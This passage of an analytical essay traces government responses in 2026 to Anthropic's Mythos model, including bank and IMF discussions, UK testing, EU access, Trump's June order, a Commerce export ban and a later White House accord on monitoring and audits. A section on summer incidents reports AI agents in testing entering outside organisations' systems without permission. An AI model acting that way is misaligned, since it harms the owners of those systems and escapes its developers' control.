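Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said that week that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic made the decision first and then promised officials it would keep to it.

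The news spread quickly among financial officials. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April, and the following week finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank. Few of those present had used Mythos, but *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, says it dominated their discussions. *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, says that war in the Middle East dominated and that Mythos "added a layer of dread".

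Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said no governance framework existed for such models. Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the global Financial Stability Board, worried that regulators might miss the target or distort the technology's development if they acted too early, and that the technology could get out of control if they acted too late. At Bailey's request, Anthropic prepared to brief the board on the flaws Mythos had found, according to a Financial Times report summarised by CeFPro.

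### Who could check the warning

On 15 April, eight days after the announcement, British ministers Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis wrote to business leaders that the government's own AI Security Institute had found Mythos much more capable at attacking computer systems than any model it had assessed before. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), added that frontier capabilities were now doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. At the new rate, capabilities would grow eightfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the old one.

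In their letter, Kendall and Jarvis recommended only the precautions companies should take against ordinary attacks, such as updating software and discussing security at board meetings. The bill they mentioned, on the security of essential services, was already before Parliament. Natalie Black of the communications regulator Ofcom then wrote to operators of essential services, linking to both the ministers' letter and the institute's test. This is unusually clear evidence that a demonstration reached officials and then the companies they supervise, but all of it falls within the attention grade.

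Britain could check Anthropic's claims in a week because it had created a testing body after ChatGPT's release. Most European regulators at the IMF meetings had not been able to test Anthropic's model, and an executive at a large European bank said it was too early to know whether the company's claims were true.

The European Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos in May, although OpenAI had offered it access to one of its own models. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. It had not yet used its existing power to designate models as systemic risks (The Parliament Magazine, *Anthropic shuts the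 EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). By 1 June Anthropic had agreed to admit the EU's cybersecurity agency to Project Glasswing, people familiar with the decision told Bloomberg (*Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). Europe had gone about eight weeks without early access, which Anthropic granted voluntarily before the Commission's new powers took effect.

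Alarm about the model also faded. Two weeks after the announcement, a group of British financial authorities and firms said the sector was prepared, according to Reuters' *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others*. The Record reported that the security expert Bruce Schneier had warned against overstating the immediate threat, because people had issued similar warnings about earlier tools. By June, Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (2026) described the first fears about the model as apparently overstated. Governments may take a lab's next warning less seriously as a result.

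### The White House order of June

Trump signed an order on 2 June that set up a voluntary process for powerful models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, it works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency measures models' hacking abilities with classified tests and decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
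3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose partners who will receive early access to improve their defences.

The order expressly avoids requiring a licence or approval for new models. Much of the rest concerns defence, including a clearing house where government and industry coordinate fixes for software flaws.

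Trump didn't name Mythos in the order, but there is fairly strong evidence that it influenced him. MeriTalk reported that policymakers and security officials had increasingly been citing the model. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to the hacking risks of frontier models. Trump's change of direction is stronger evidence. He had revoked Biden's testing rules 17 months before the order, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

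Concerns about competition limited how far Trump's order went. He had withdrawn an earlier version over fears that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) likens the final order closely to Biden's system. But Biden's order required companies to report their tests, while participation under Trump's is voluntary, so a lab in a hurry can still skip the month of testing.

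### Eighteen days of binding restraint

Ten days later the Commerce Department used an existing power to order Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026; Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

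The Commerce Department withdrew its export control order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted.

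This is the strongest restraint any government placed on a frontier model after a landmark release, and it came three days after the launch. The government wanted to control who used the models, and did not order Anthropic to make them safer or to stop training their successors. It was less strict with OpenAI. According to DW, officials only asked that company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic had been fighting the administration in court since the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and their poor relationship may have contributed to the harsher treatment, though nobody has shown this.

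The order encouraged politicians abroad to seek faster AI development. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) quotes leaders in several European countries who said the cut-off had exposed their dependence on the United States. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his country for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. A German member of the European Parliament wanted the EU to pool computing power with Britain, Canada and others. In *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the French AI and Digital Council treated the cut-off as the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch" and urged greater digital autonomy.

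Most of this was talk. The European Commission had published a plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity on 3 June, nine days before the cut-off, but had not settled how to finance it. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Nolan that the fear of falling behind benefits the companies developing the technology. But the episode weakened the hope that alarmed governments will slow the race, because when one country restrains a model by cutting off foreigners, it gives other countries a new reason to build their own.

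### Incidents compared with releases

In the summer of 2026, several labs disclosed that AI agents they were testing had entered outside organisations' systems without permission. Governments responded about as strongly as they had to Mythos Preview, though the incidents might have prompted a stronger response. Labs don't choose when such incidents happen, as they do with demonstrations, and outsiders suffer the intrusion. The incidents were also evidence that developers can lose control of their own systems, while Mythos Preview mainly showed what a person could do with one.

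| Grade | After Mythos Preview and its successors | After the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Meetings with banks, letters to companies | A federal task force and a consumer-protection investigation |
| Voluntary process | Early access for the US government | An accord on controls and audits |
| Binding restraint | An export order lasting 18 days | None identified by late November |
| Support for competing faster | European calls for home-grown AI | Tighter US chip controls, with no known link to the incidents |

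On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, outside auditors, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems found. The monitoring should prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, behaviour similar to that in the summer's incidents. The June order had no comparable provision on developers' control over their own agents.

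The incidents changed what officials asked for, but compliance remained voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised self-policing. His vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Crowell & Moring saw the administration moving towards lighter regulation just as safety concerns were rising. The accord's effect is also hard to separate from that of Mythos Preview, because officials who had spent the spring worrying about AI hacking were better prepared to take the incidents seriously.

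The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, may be more forceful. Baker Botts expects its investigation of leading AI companies to compel executives to testify and hand over documents, and links this pressure to the breaches. But Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the largest breach. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep competitors out. He wants to enforce existing law, which is how Italy in 2023 and the Commerce Department in June were able to act quickly.

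California and New York enacted AI safety laws before Mythos Preview and the summer's incidents. California's governor signed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Both laws belong to the slower reaction to ChatGPT, since California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. By contrast, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

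### Since October

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. It first met in late October and is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Another order, signed on the same day as the accord, directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and calls for a draft legal definition by late November. The order places no duties on companies, as Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

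The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA noted in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) that he didn't say whether the warning channel was working. The channel would be a plausible response to the summer's events, but neither government has publicly given them as its reason.

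Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month and, according to Bessent, agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he added that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Two days before Trump arrived, the Commerce Department had tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Kimi K3 had shown in July how close a Chinese lab was to the frontier, but no known statement gives it as the reason for the new controls.

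Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models. The Democrats won both chambers in the 3 November elections, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, so the next Congress can investigate the administration's choices more aggressively. Any bill it passes would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
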